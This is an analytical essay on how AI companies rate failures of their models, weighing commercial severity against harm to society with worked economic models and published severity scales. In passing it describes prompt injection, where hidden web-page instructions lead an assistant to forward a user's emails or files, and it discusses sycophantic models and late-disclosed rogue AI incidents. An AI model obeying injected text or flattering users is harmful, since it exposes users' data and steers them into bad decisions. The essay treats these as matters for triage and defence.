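# Commercial Severity and Societal Harm in the Triage of AI Model Failures

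## What a severity rating measures

Triage means sorting reported failures by how serious they are, so that engineers know which to fix first, which to fix later and which to leave alone. Large software projects need it because they have more faults than anyone can repair promptly. The word comes from medicine. Kampe's *Bug Severity and Priority*, a course note for software students, describes how battlefield doctors divided casualties into those beyond help, those who would recover without urgent treatment, and those whom prompt treatment could save.

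A language model can leak a customer's data, as any software can, but it can also give bad advice, insult someone or help a fraudster write letters. Companies that develop AI models give each failure a severity rating, usually a word such as "critical" or "low". The rating expresses how bad the failure is, but often doesn't specify whom it is bad for.

Suppose a chatbot has two faults. When a user asks it to rank the great poets, it puts its maker's chief executive first. Screenshots spread and newspapers print them, but nobody comes to any harm. When users ask how long to wait between doses of two common drugs, the chatbot occasionally gives an interval that is too short. Most of these users check with a pharmacist or never act on the answer. A few follow it, and some of those end up in hospital, where no one asks what they had been reading. The engineers have time to fix only one fault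 this week. The dosing error does far more harm, so by that measure it should come first. But the poet ranking has drawn press coverage, and the company may not have heard about the dosing error.

### From report to repair

AI companies publish outlines of how they handle reports. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, lists the stages for a critical safety incident as detection and triage, then investigation, mitigation and response, then external reporting. The working rules are easier to see in an ordinary software project. Mozilla's *Triage for Bugzilla* contains the instructions for people who sort bugs in the Firefox browser, and most of the steps also apply to AI failures.

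A triager first checks whether the failure can be reproduced. If a report lacks the steps to do so, the triager asks the reporter for them, and may close the report as "incomplete" if no answer comes. If the reporter has shared everything they know and the engineers have run out of ideas, the triager marks the bug "stalled", which takes it off the list of bugs awaiting triage.

Language models make this step harder because the same question can produce different answers on different tries. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, some of them at the large AI developers. The developers said that to repair a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, such as through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the reporting forms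 asked for the model's name and left the rest to free text or omitted it. A conscientious triager might therefore close a report from a user who writes only "it was wrong about my tablets".

If the failure recurs, the triager rates its severity and makes sure that it has reached the right team. At Mozilla, a triager who finds a bug filed under the wrong component can move it to the right one. If the bug is in the top two of the four severity levels, the triager must also alert the managers of the next release so that nobody loses track of it.

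Developers then fix the bug or leave it, often by default. Suppose Mozilla ships a version of Firefox without fixing a backlogged bug that has one of the two lower severity ratings. If the bug is still open at the next version, Mozilla counts it as "wontfix" for that version too. Nobody has to review the bug again, so an early low rating can leave it unfixed for a long time.

A failure can be rated only after someone notices it, so a high severity rating does not guarantee that the failure was discovered or disclosed promptly. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI labelled two incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

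### Severity and priority

Severity is how bad a failure is, while priority is its place in the queue to be fixed. Mozilla's *BMO/UserGuide/BugFields*, the manual for the company's bug tracker, treats severity as the impact of a bug and as one input to its priority. Mozilla defines priority as the importance of a bug and the order in which engineers should fix it compared with others. More severe failures usually get higher priority. Microsoft, for example, commits to always prioritising the issues in its online services that it rates "important" or "critical".

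Severity and the order of repairs can also differ for good reasons. The battlefield doctors began with the patients whom treatment would help, rather than those with the worst wounds. The time a repair takes matters in the same way. Suppose a team can work on only one failure at a time. Failure A does 100 units of harm a week and takes 20 weeks to fix. Failure B does 10 units a week and takes one week to fix. If the team starts with A, then A does harm for 20 weeks and B for 21, for a total of 2,000 + 210 = 2,210 units. If the team starts with B, then B does harm for one week and A for 21, for a total of 10 + 2,100 = 2,110 units, which is 100 fewer.

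So a team that cares only about harm should fix the milder failure first. The general rule is to divide each failure's weekly harm by the number of weeks its repair would take, and to start with the largest result (here 5 for A and 10 for B). Someone who sees the order of repairs but not how long each takes could easily mistake this team for one that neglects serious harm.

### Security flaws and content failures

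Before a company rates an AI failure, it usually decides what kind of failure it is. A security flaw is a weakness that gives an attacker access to data, accounts or actions they should not have. For example, someone might hide instructions in a web page, and an AI assistant that reads the page might obey them and forward its user's emails to a stranger. This is a prompt injection, in which a model wrongly obeys text from an outside source, and in this case it exposes a security flaw. A content failure is an output that is harmful, false or biased, whether or not anyone attacked the system. The ranking of poets and the dosing error are content failures, and so is the typical result of a jailbreak, an input with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

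Microsoft and OpenAI handle security flaws separately from problems with a model's output. Microsoft rates the severity of security flaws in its AI systems but classifies content-related issues only as "in scope" or "out of scope" for investigation. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) from its policy on software vulnerabilities and asks people to report them through other channels.

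There are technical reasons for the separation. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explained why Google wants content complaints to come through the feedback button in its products rather than its reward programme for security researchers. The button records the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem. The remedy also tends to be long-term safety training across the whole model. An engineer can't correct a model's tendency to misstate drug doses by changing a single line of code, as is often possible with a faulty access check.

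Whether a company treats an incident as a security matter or a research finding may affect how soon it reports it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI ran a traditional security response to one incident in 2026, which had security consequences for the model-hosting company Hugging Face, but regarded another as a research finding. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they become aware of it. A company that classifies an event as research may not think to track that deadline. OpenAI has since created a separate process, described in its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models behave in unexpected or concerning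 ways.

Whether a failure involves security or content does not determine whether it endangers the company or the public. The stolen emails belong to a user, who may suffer more from the theft than the company does. The poets embarrassed the company somewhat but did not harm the public.

### Two kinds of severity

Commercial severity is the loss a company can expect from a failure, through lost revenue, damaged reputation, legal penalties or stolen property. Societal harm severity is the harm users and third parties can expect from it, regardless of who pays. Third parties are people who neither use nor buy the AI system, such as a pensioner who receives a letter that a fraudster wrote with it.

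A company's losses can, in principle, be measured in money. Harm to people needs another measure, and the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) provide one for businesses of every size and sector. Under the Principles, companies are to judge the severity of their effects on people by "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is for each person, scope is how many people it reaches, and irremediability is the extent to which those people cannot be restored to their previous situation. The dosing error rates high on scale because it can put someone in hospital, and high on irremediability if the damage is permanent. It affects few people each day, but its scope grows for as long as the fault remains.

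Irremediability matters especially for triage because some effects become impossible to remedy if the company responds late. When a company cannot address everything at once, the United Nations says it should start with the most severe effects or with those that delay would make irremediable. Severity here is relative to the other effects the company has found, so a low rank means only that another effect is worse, and the company should still address the lower-ranked one.

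These three criteria describe a harm that happens, but a triager must also consider how likely it is. If a million people a month ask the chatbot about the two drugs, one answer in 10,000 is wrong, and one in 20 people who read a wrong answer follows it and falls ill, there will be 100 wrong answers and five sick people a month. All these numbers are guesses until somebody measures them, and a triager who opens a single complaint sees only one wrong answer. Researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted raised the same difficulty about subtle misinformation and about sycophancy, which is some models' tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Either can look trivial in one conversation and become severe across millions. Longpre and colleagues therefore built a reporting form with separate entries for severity to individuals and severity to society.

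Writers on company reporting distinguish salient human rights issues, which are among the gravest risks to people from a company's activities, from material issues, which matter to the company's finances. The United Nations permits companies to include human rights checks in their ordinary risk management, but only if those checks go beyond "material risks to the company itself". Under a newer idea, double materiality, investors should consider both a company's effects on the world and how those effects come back to affect its finances. *The saliency-materiality nexus*, a report for investors, recommends focusing on areas where severe human rights harms and financial risks overlap. This is sensible for an investor with limited attention, but it offers no guidance on grave harms that carry little financial risk.

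In everyday triage, a single field often records both kinds of severity. Mozilla's *Defect Severity* lists, among its examples of second-level bugs, those that could drive a user to another browser and those that involve contractual partners. The first example reflects both user annoyance and lost business, while the second is commercial. Mozilla is open about this, and for a browser the mixture may do little damage. However, readers cannot treat a severity label as a statement about harm without checking how the company defines it.

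### Where the two rankings part

If each kind of severity is simply high or low, there are four combinations.

| | Low societal harm severity | High societal harm severity |
|---|---|---|
| **High commercial severity** | A shop's chatbot offers every customer a 90 per cent discount. | An AI assistant exposes patients' records, and lawsuits follow. |
| **Low commercial severity** | A chatbot misnumbers the items in a list. | A model writes convincing letters for a fraudster, and no victim learns which model wrote them. |

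A company guided by its own losses would treat the discount and the fraudster's letters differently from a company guided by harm. The first would hurry to correct the discount and might leave the letters for later, while the second would do the reverse. A business might lean towards its own losses for economic reasons. The leaked records and the misnumbered list don't help distinguish the two companies, because both would fix the leak quickly and let the list wait. A long history of prompt repairs to data leaks is therefore compatible with either motive.

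What would count as evidence, then? Suppose the company with the invented chatbot corrects its ranking of poets within a day and leaves the dosing error alone for eight months. That looks bad, and it may be bad. But the engineers may have been unable to reproduce the dosing error from the reports they had. Or they may have had no good repair. One added instruction might settle the poets, while a blunt filter on questions about medicines would take correct answers away from a great many people. The company may also have looked at the dosing error and judged the harm to be low. If that judgement was honest but wrong, people still got hurt, and the fault lay in the estimate. (A company that saves money by estimating low does have less reason to check its sums.)

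Stronger evidence would remove some of these explanations. An internal document might show that staff had rated the harm as high, had a workable repair, and postponed the repair because of its effect on revenue. Without such a document, one could compare failures that threatened the company with different financial losses but were about equally harmful, were about equally hard to fix, and came to the company's attention at about the same time. Published rating rules are also useful evidence. If a company's scale leaves out a type of harm, no amount of that harm will raise the rating, although staff may still act on it outside the scale.

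The timing of a repair can also be informative. If a failure sits in the queue for months and the company repairs it two days after a newspaper story, the repair was probably feasible all along. But the story may also have increased the risk to users. Organisations that receive flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that, to set priorities, they need to know whether the person reporting a flaw has gone public or is about to. A company afraid of bad press would want to know this, but so would one that worries only about users, because anybody can copy a jailbreak once it is public, so the expected harm rises at the same time as the expected embarrassment.

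## Why a company's ranking can differ from society's

A software company pays to fix flaws in its product, but its customers suffer most of the damage if a fix comes late. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how this affects a vendor that knows about an ordinary security flaw and must decide when to release the patch.

### The patching model

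Rushing a patch costs more, so the vendor saves money by waiting, but customers lose money while attackers exploit the flaw. The vendor bears only part of that loss, perhaps by compensating some customers and losing the business of a few others. Because it pays the full cost of hurrying but gets only part of the benefit, it patches later than would be best for the vendor and its customers combined.

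Some invented figures show how long the delay can be. Suppose that a patch delivered in T weeks costs the vendor $1.6 million divided by T, and that customers lose $100,000 for every week they wait. In thousands of dollars, the total cost to everyone is

1,600/T + 100T

This is lowest at four weeks, when the patch costs $400,000 and customers lose another $400,000. But if the vendor bears only a quarter of its customers' loss, the sum it wants to minimise is

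1,600/T + 25T

The vendor's own costs are lowest if it takes eight weeks. Waiting that long cuts them from $500,000 to $400,000 but raises the total cost from $800,000 to $1 million. The fraction of the harm to others that a company expects to bear itself is called its internalised share, λ (lambda). With these cost curves, the vendor takes 1/√λ times as long as it should, so a vendor that bore 1 per cent of the loss would take ten times as long as it should.

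A disclosure deadline can change when a vendor releases a patch. An organisation such as CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, tells the vendor about a flaw privately and publishes it after a fixed period, whether or not a patch exists. Publication alerts attackers, so customers' losses grow faster. Suppose those losses would rise from $100,000 to $500,000 a week after a four-week deadline. The vendor bears a quarter of them, so its share would rise from $25,000 to $125,000 a week. Delaying the patch from week four to week five would save only $80,000 in engineering costs, so the vendor releases it at week four, before the faster losses begin.

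However, the threat affects the vendor only through the share of the loss it bears. A vendor that bore 5 per cent of the loss would, if left alone, patch after about 18 weeks. Under the four-week deadline it would patch after eight weeks, leaving customers unprotected for four weeks while attackers knew about the flaw. The total cost would be $2.6 million, against $1.9 million with no deadline. The vendor would meet an eight-week deadline, and the total cost would fall to $1 million. Because the shortest deadline isn't always the best, Arora and his co-authors treat the length of the protected period as something for a public-spirited planner to calculate.

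Disclosure deadlines suit some AI failures better than others. Publishing a jailbreak or a prompt injection helps attackers, much as publishing a software flaw does. There is less reason to keep a chatbot's error about drug doses private for long, because publishing it mostly helps users, who learn to check the answer. Publication still puts pressure on the company, but through embarrassment rather than the risk of attack.

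### A formula for AI failures

For an AI company, speed is only one of the choices. It may decide not to fix a failure at all, and a fix can cost it revenue as well as engineering time. A simple formula covers these cases:

Company's value of fixing = λH + R − G − C

Society's value of fixing = H − C

H is the harm to others that the fix would prevent, and λ is the share of that harm that the company would have borne. R is the reputational loss the company would avoid by making the fix. G is the revenue it would give up, for example because the repaired model refuses requests that customers were paying for. C is the cost of the fix. H, R, G and C are all measured in money, which for H means putting a price on injuries and other things that have no market price.

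Society's sum leaves out R and G because the formula makes the simplifying assumption that they are transfers between firms or people. When an annoyed customer moves to a competitor, the competitor gains the revenue that the company loses. When customers stop paying because a fix took away something they liked, they keep the money or spend it elsewhere. But if an overly broad filter withholds correct medical answers from people who needed them, those people lose something that nobody else gains, and fixing the failure is worth less to society than H − C. If a scare drives people away from a useful product and they find nothing as good, part of R is also a real loss to society.

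Under that assumption, consider three invented failures. The first is an embarrassing output that does almost no harm. The second spreads harm across third parties, as when a model helps fraudsters write letters. The third is a leak of customers' data.

| $ million | A: embarrassing output | B: diffuse harm to third parties | C: data leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to others (H) | 0.1 | 20 | 10 |
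| Internalised share (λ) | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Reputational loss (R) | 5 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Revenue given up (G) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost of the fix (C) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Company's value of fixing** | **4.51** | **−0.9** | **8** |
| **Society's value of fixing** | **−0.4** | **19.5** | **9** |

For example, the value to the company of fixing the diffuse harm is 0.02 × 20 + 0.2 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.9. The company gains most from fixing the leak, then the embarrassing output, and would lose money by fixing the diffuse harm. If it is short of engineers, it might start with the embarrassing output, which takes half as much work to fix as the leak. Society gains most from fixing the diffuse harm, then the leak. It would leave the embarrassing output alone because the repair costs more than the harm.

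The company does give the diffuse harm some weight, equivalent to $400,000. If the fix cost no revenue, it would be worth $100,000 to the company, which might then schedule it. But the fix would still rank last, and a team without time to fix every failure might never reach it.

Whether the company acts depends on λ, the share of the diffuse harm it bears. The fix breaks even when 20λ + 0.2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0, which gives a λ of 6.5 per cent. To rank above the embarrassing output, the fix must be worth more than $4.51 million to the company, which requires a λ of about 29 per cent. Ranking above the leak requires 46.5 per cent. A law that made the company bear a tenth of the diffuse harm would therefore make the fix profitable, but the company would still give it lower priority than the embarrassing output, a joke about the chief executive.

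Publicity could have the same effect. With λ still at 2 per cent, the fix becomes worthwhile once the reputational loss rises from $0.2 million to $1.1 million, and it takes priority over the embarrassing output at about $5.6 million.

I chose none of these figures from life, and they show only that the two rankings can come apart, not how often they do.

They also describe a company that counts only money. Managers who care about harm for its own sake would give H more weight, and their ranking would move towards society's, as it would if λ rose.

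### Which harms have a low internalised share

Several moderate gaps can combine to produce an internalised share as low as 2 per cent. Suppose that half of the victims of the fraudster's letters realise what happened to them, that one in five of those finds out which model wrote the letter, and that one in five of those recovers the full loss from the developer. The developer then pays for 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2 per cent, of the harm.

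A company can especially easily avoid paying for harm that is spread thinly across many people. If two million people lose $10 each, the total is $20 million, but nobody hires a lawyer over $10. When an injury takes years to appear, the company may have withdrawn the model and deleted the records of its output by then. Its managers may also give little weight today to a payment ten years away. Harm is even harder to trace to the company when an AI answer was one of several causes. A patient who took two drugs too close together might blame the pharmacist, the leaflet or their own memory. People harmed by a system they never used have no account or contract with the company, and often don't know that an AI model was involved.

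*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates two ways the law can fail to make injurers pay. In the "disappearing defendant" problem, nobody brings the injurer to court. In the "judgment proof" problem, a court orders payment but the injurer doesn't have the money. Both problems lead the injurer to take the wrong amount of care.

The distinction matters because a remedy for low recovery can make the company's limited assets a bigger problem. If victims recover only a fiftieth of the harm, a court could in principle bring λ back to 1 by awarding fifty times the damage in the few cases that reach it. But an award that large is more likely to exceed what the company owns.

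*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how people and companies behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, since they can't lose more than they have. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

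How much this distorts a company's choices depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take due care. Suppose an AI company has $500 million in assets and one of its models has a 2 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage. A safeguard that costs $800,000 would halve that chance and prevent $10 million in expected harm, so society should want it.

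Under strict liability, the safeguard reduces the company's expected loss by only 0.001 × $500 million, or $500,000, so the company doesn't buy it. Under a negligence rule that counts the safeguard as due care, a company that buys it owes nothing even if the accident happens. The company therefore avoids the whole expected loss of 0.002 × $500 million, or $1 million, which makes the safeguard worth buying. For this reason, Shavell thinks the problem is less pronounced under negligence, but it doesn't disappear. With assets of $300 million, the company would avoid an expected loss of only $600,000 and would again go without the safeguard. A court also has to know what due care was, which in a triage case means knowing what was in the company's queue and what it could have repaired.

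Once a harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, λ falls as the harm grows. A company with $500 million can bear at most 5 per cent of a $10 billion disaster and 2.5 per cent of a $20 billion one, and under strict liability it would spend the same amount on preventing either. This limit matters to the richest technology companies only in a catastrophe, but a few dozen serious injuries might bankrupt a start-up that sells a medical chatbot.

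A company that can't pay for the harm it might cause has little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 insures against the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. A government can make insurance compulsory. In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can observe how careful the company is and set the premium to match. If the insurer can't, requiring full cover makes things worse, because the company no longer has even its own assets at stake and takes no care. An insurer of AI companies would thus need to see which failures they had found and left unrepaired, and few companies would want to disclose that.

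The alternative is to regulate safety directly. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, set out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. For harms with a low λ, the chances that the injurer can't pay or won't be sued both favour regulation. Knowledge of the risk often favours liability, because an AI company usually learns of its models' failures before any regulator does.

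### Reputation as a proxy for harm

Someone who trusts markets more than courts could argue that a company's ranking differs little from society's even when its legal liability is small, because customers leave products that hurt them. If large harms always cause large reputational losses, a company that looks only at its revenue will fix roughly the right failures.

The argument is exactly right in one special case, when buyers know what a failure would cost them after any compensation. They would then pay that much less for the product. The company's reputational loss would be (1 − λ)H, and adding the λH it already bears would give H, the full harm. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and prevents $100 in accident losses. Buyers who understand the risk will pay $25 more for a saw with the guard, so the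 manufacturer fits one even without the threat of a lawsuit.

Real buyers know less, but they can still react strongly. Tylenol, a painkiller, fell from 35 to 5 per cent of its market in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. It recovered to 24 per cent after its maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave out coupons for free Tylenol. In 1996 the juice company Odwalla lost 90 per cent of its natural juice sales after bacteria in its products killed one person and sickened sixty others. Safety can also attract buyers. Volvo charges more for its cars, apparently because of their crash-test record, and Cirrus outsold other makers of small four-seat planes partly because its planes have a parachute for the whole aircraft.

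Polinsky and Shavell expect market pressure to be strongest for products that sell widely. Journalists and regulators watch such products closely, and a large firm with several products has more to lose from a damaged reputation. They contrast these products with a local manufacturer's space heaters, whose faults would probably not make the news. By this reasoning, the most popular chatbots should face considerable market pressure, and a small company's specialised tool much less.

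But Tylenol and Odwalla were unusually favourable cases for the argument, because the victims had consumed the product, they fell ill quickly, and investigators could trace the cause. Polinsky and Shavell say that the market responds weakly when losses are small, rare, hard to trace, delayed by years or concealed. Nearly the same conditions make λ small, so reputation tends to fail on the same harms that liability misses.

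The reputational loss a company expects from a failure is the damage exposure would cause multiplied by the chance of exposure. The company can reduce that loss by fixing the failure, which also reduces the harm to users, or by concealing it, which leaves users at risk for longer. Concern for its reputation gives the company a motive to do either, and concealment may cost less.

A company's reputation can also suffer without much harm to society. Audi's American sales fell from 74,000 cars in 1985 to fewer than 23,000 three years later, after reports that its cars accelerated on their own. A government study later attributed the acceleration to driver error, and the cars may have had no mechanical fault. Audi lost the sales whatever the cause, so a company in that position has good commercial reasons to rank the scare first.

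AI products weaken the argument in another way, because the person who pays, the person who uses the system and the person who gets hurt are often different people. A bank may buy a chatbot to answer its customers' questions. If the chatbot misleads them, its developer loses business only if the customers complain and the bank then switches supplier. Sometimes users even like what harms them. A sycophantic model that encourages a bad business plan may keep its subscriber longer than a frank one would, so fixing the sycophancy could drive customers away. In that case G is large, R is close to zero, and customer loyalty does not show that the model serves its users well.

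The argument that market forces punish firms for the harm they cause has few defenders when the harm falls on third parties. Polinsky and Shavell, who doubt that liability to customers is worth its cost for many widely sold products, think the case for liability to strangers is stronger. Their examples are fishermen whose waters an oil spill ruins and homeowners near a chemical factory that explodes. Market forces don't punish the firm in these cases because the victims were never its customers. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found a similar pattern in share prices. British firms suffered reputational losses when they had wronged customers or investors, but not when they had wronged third parties. If a fraudster uses an AI model to write a letter that cheats a pensioner out of savings, the pensioner has no subscription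 to cancel, and the fraudster, who may well have one, has no complaint about the product.

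## How published severity scales rate different failures

Microsoft publishes the scale its security staff use to rate flaws in AI systems. The scale records what Microsoft had to decide before the reports came in, namely which flaws to call serious, but it doesn't show how the staff treated a particular report.

Most scales of this kind come from computer security, which limits what they can measure. Wei and Heim (2026) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that safety measures protect people from an AI system, while security measures protect the system from people. A security scale may therefore have no way to rate a model that harms its users without any attack.

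### Microsoft's classification

Microsoft uses four ratings: critical, important, moderate and low. For a prompt injection, the rating depends on what the attacker gains and how much the victim has to do. If hidden instructions make an AI assistant send its owner's files to a stranger without the owner doing anything (a "zero-click" attack), Microsoft rates it critical. If the owner first has to click on something, Microsoft rates it important.

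Other flaws let an attacker work out private information from a model's answers. Their rating depends on what the attacker learns and how confidential it is.

| What the attacker can work out | Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a working copy of the model | Critical | Important | Low |
| The contents of individual training records | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Unknown sensitive details in a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
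| Whether a given record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| What another user typed | Important | Low | Low |

Microsoft rates a flaw critical if it lets someone copy a confidential model, which is the company's property. It gives a lower rating, "important", to a flaw that lets someone extract another customer's confidential messages from the model. A company that ranked these flaws purely by harm to its users would probably reverse the two ratings.

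Still, this is weaker evidence of commercial motive than it looks. Microsoft would also rate it critical if an attacker took the same messages through a zero-click prompt injection. A stolen model can also hurt the public, because whoever holds the copy can run it without the developer's safeguards. A company could therefore give model theft the top rating out of concern about either its property or misuse.

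Microsoft is more lenient about attacks that reveal whether a record was in the training data. Its table lists them as "moderate", however confidential the records are. If a hospital trains a model only on the records of patients at its HIV clinic, an attacker who confirms that a man's record was in the training data learns that he is a patient there. The harm to him is grave and can't be undone, so it would rank high on two of the United Nations' three criteria.

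For most training data, that rating seems fair. Knowing that someone's record was one among many millions reveals very little, the attacker must already have a guess at the record, and Microsoft counts the flaw only if the attack gives a sufficiently confident answer. The clinic's case is unusual, but Microsoft describes its tables as guidelines and also considers how easy an attack is, so a careful triager could give the clinic a higher rating.

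Microsoft's content failures fall into eleven categories, including self-harm, hate speech, election integrity, fairness, inappropriate language and help with chemical or biological weapons. Microsoft sorts these failures only into in scope and out of scope, so the scale does not rate a chatbot that encourages suicide as more severe than one that swears.

Microsoft explains that "context matters" and that the field is still emerging. When deciding scope, its staff consider how deep the model's response went, whether the information was available elsewhere, and how the user was interacting with the system. The company says it has no ratings "at this stage", but that it welcomes reports about societal harm and will use them to develop its standards.

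The importance of context is a good reason for Microsoft not to have a fixed table that gives every content failure in a category the same rating. A swear word, for example, matters more in a toy than in a tool for programmers. But this doesn't explain why a triager who has looked at the context can't record a severity. Context varies for security flaws too, and Microsoft handles this by asking how confidential the data was and whether the victim had to click. It could ask similar questions about content, such as how many people saw the output and whether they could recover from acting on it.

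The lack of a rating also doesn't prove neglect. Microsoft's security team doesn't accept reports of child sexual abuse material and sends them to separate channels, but this doesn't mean the company considers such material trivial. Content failures may get prompt attention from people who never use the security scale. However, Microsoft's promise to prioritise important and critical flaws doesn't cover failures without a rating.

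Some failures barely fit the list in the first place. Take the chatbot that misstates how long to wait between doses of two drugs. Microsoft's category for false information covers content "created with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding", and the chatbot had no such intent. A determined triager might file the error under self-harm, since that category includes encouraging behaviour that may lead to injury. (The list isn't exhaustive, so the triager could also accept the report without a category.)

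The error doesn't qualify as a security flaw either. Microsoft (2023) requires that an attacker have altered a valid input in a way that consistently makes the model go wrong; finding examples of incorrect output isn't enough. A 2019 Microsoft guide drew on research into both malicious and accidental failures of machine learning but covered only the malicious ones, so Microsoft's system has never had an obvious category for errors that no attacker caused.

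### The general security scales

Security teams in most industries use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which gives a flaw a score from 0 to 10. An analyst records how easy the attack is and how far it compromises the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system, and a formula calculates the score. Under version 3.1, an easy remote attack that exposes confidential data scores 7.5, or "high", if it requires no action by the victim, and 6.5, or "medium", if the victim has to click. Microsoft's zero-click rule is based on the same distinction.

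The basic score ignores how many people the flaw affects and what happens to them afterwards. Version 4.0, published in 2023, includes a label for flaws that could injure someone, but the label doesn't change the score. An organisation that uses the software can raise its own score for a flaw that endangers people in its setting. A chatbot that gives bad advice without being attacked may score zero, because that is the score whenever the analyst records no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

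Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed a newer method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). The analyst answers a short series of questions that lead to an action rather than a score. A software supplier asks whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how useful it is to attackers, how much control it gives them and how it could affect public safety. Depending on the answers, the supplier defers the repair, schedules it, brings it forward or starts it immediately.

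SSVC defines safety broadly enough to include financial loss, environmental damage and psychological harm that sends people to therapy. Two technically identical flaws can therefore lead to different actions if only one endangers the public. This matters for AI because it shows that a security team can weigh harm to third parties in ordinary triage. But SSVC assesses vulnerabilities, and a model that flatters its users into bad decisions doesn't have one in the usual sense.

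Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for others, publishes ratings specifically for AI flaws, from P1 (the most serious) to P5. According to the change log of its *Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy*, the company added its first ratings for language models in December 2023. It rated prompt injection, training data poisoning and unsafe handling of a model's output P1, and flaws that give a model excessive permissions P2. In July 2024 it added eight kinds of bias, including systemic bias and bias in the training data, and marked each "varies". Those ratings were still in place in version 1.15.1, in March 2025. *VRT Update (1.19.1)*, a later revision, concerns other kinds of flaw.

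"Varies" is more useful than no rating, since a triager can still decide that a particular bias is a P1. But a researcher who reports a prompt injection starts with the highest rating and may have to be persuaded to accept a lower one, while a researcher who reports that a model marks down job applicants from one ethnic group starts with no set priority and has to argue for a high one.

The security scales also rate some failures differently from each other. HackerOne's *AI Security Bounty Engagement Help Guide*, from another bounty platform, suggests "medium" for a flaw that discloses sensitive data about another user and "low" for getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions its operator gives it. Microsoft doesn't count revealing the system prompt as a vulnerability.

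Intigriti, a third platform, tells customers that they can often score security findings with CVSS but need their own severity model for harmful output. It reasons, sensibly, that the same response matters more in a child's product than in an internal tool for developers. But it describes the difference as one of "business, brand, and regulatory risk", which leaves out any risk to the child. A customer who followed this advice literally would design a scale of commercial severity.

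### Scales built around harm

The MIT AI Incident Tracker begins from the other end. Its developers take reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue compiled mostly from news stories, and rate how much harm each incident did, from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). The research group MIT FutureTech gave a version of the scale to a panel of experts who were estimating the dangers of AI. It has ten categories of harm, including these:

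| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Up to 1,000 people identifiable |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Up to 1 million people identifiable |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people affected |
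| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global loss of privacy |

Unlike Microsoft's scale, this one doesn't require an attacker, and it doesn't matter who owns the system or whether anyone will sue. The dosing error would be a 2 if it put several people in hospital and killed nobody.

A severe injury is rated "minor" because the scale has to extend as far as human extinction, so most of the harm chatbots do to people will fall within the lowest three levels. That may be fine for a policymaker comparing AI risks over five years. A triager would find it very coarse, since a fault that has killed one person gets the same rating as one that has killed ninety.

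Mylius (2025) meant the severity scores in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* for comparisons within a category, and does not claim that a 3 in one category is as bad as a 3 in another. But MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level whenever a risk involved several kinds of harm, which requires comparing categories. On this version of the scale, one death and the loss of $2 million both rate a 3.

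The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table*, written for officials who assess AI systems, covers harm to the government as well as to the public. It has separate rows for harm to people, unfair discrimination, privacy and the government's reputation, each with five levels. At the worst level of reputational damage, a minister loses confidence in the agency. The separate rows let a reader see whether a project threatens the government or the public more. But the separation is incomplete, because the worst level of discrimination includes "public outrage, potential legal action, and a profound loss of trust in government". An official might therefore hesitate to give the highest rating to severe discrimination that nobody had noticed.

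### How reliable the ratings are

The MIT tracker covers too many incidents for a small team to rate by hand, so a language model rates them. Mylius describes two steps. The model first summarises the reports of an incident, lists the harms and classifies the risk. Then, in a separate request, it rates how severe each harm was using only the structured list of harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports led to misclassification.

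When Mylius spot-checked the results, about 20 per cent of incidents were rated one or two points away from what a human would give. Disagreement was more common in qualitative categories, such as toxic content, than in numerical ones. In a few cases the gap was much wider, sometimes because the original reports lacked detail or contradicted each other. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, which covers 1,600 incidents, says that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study.

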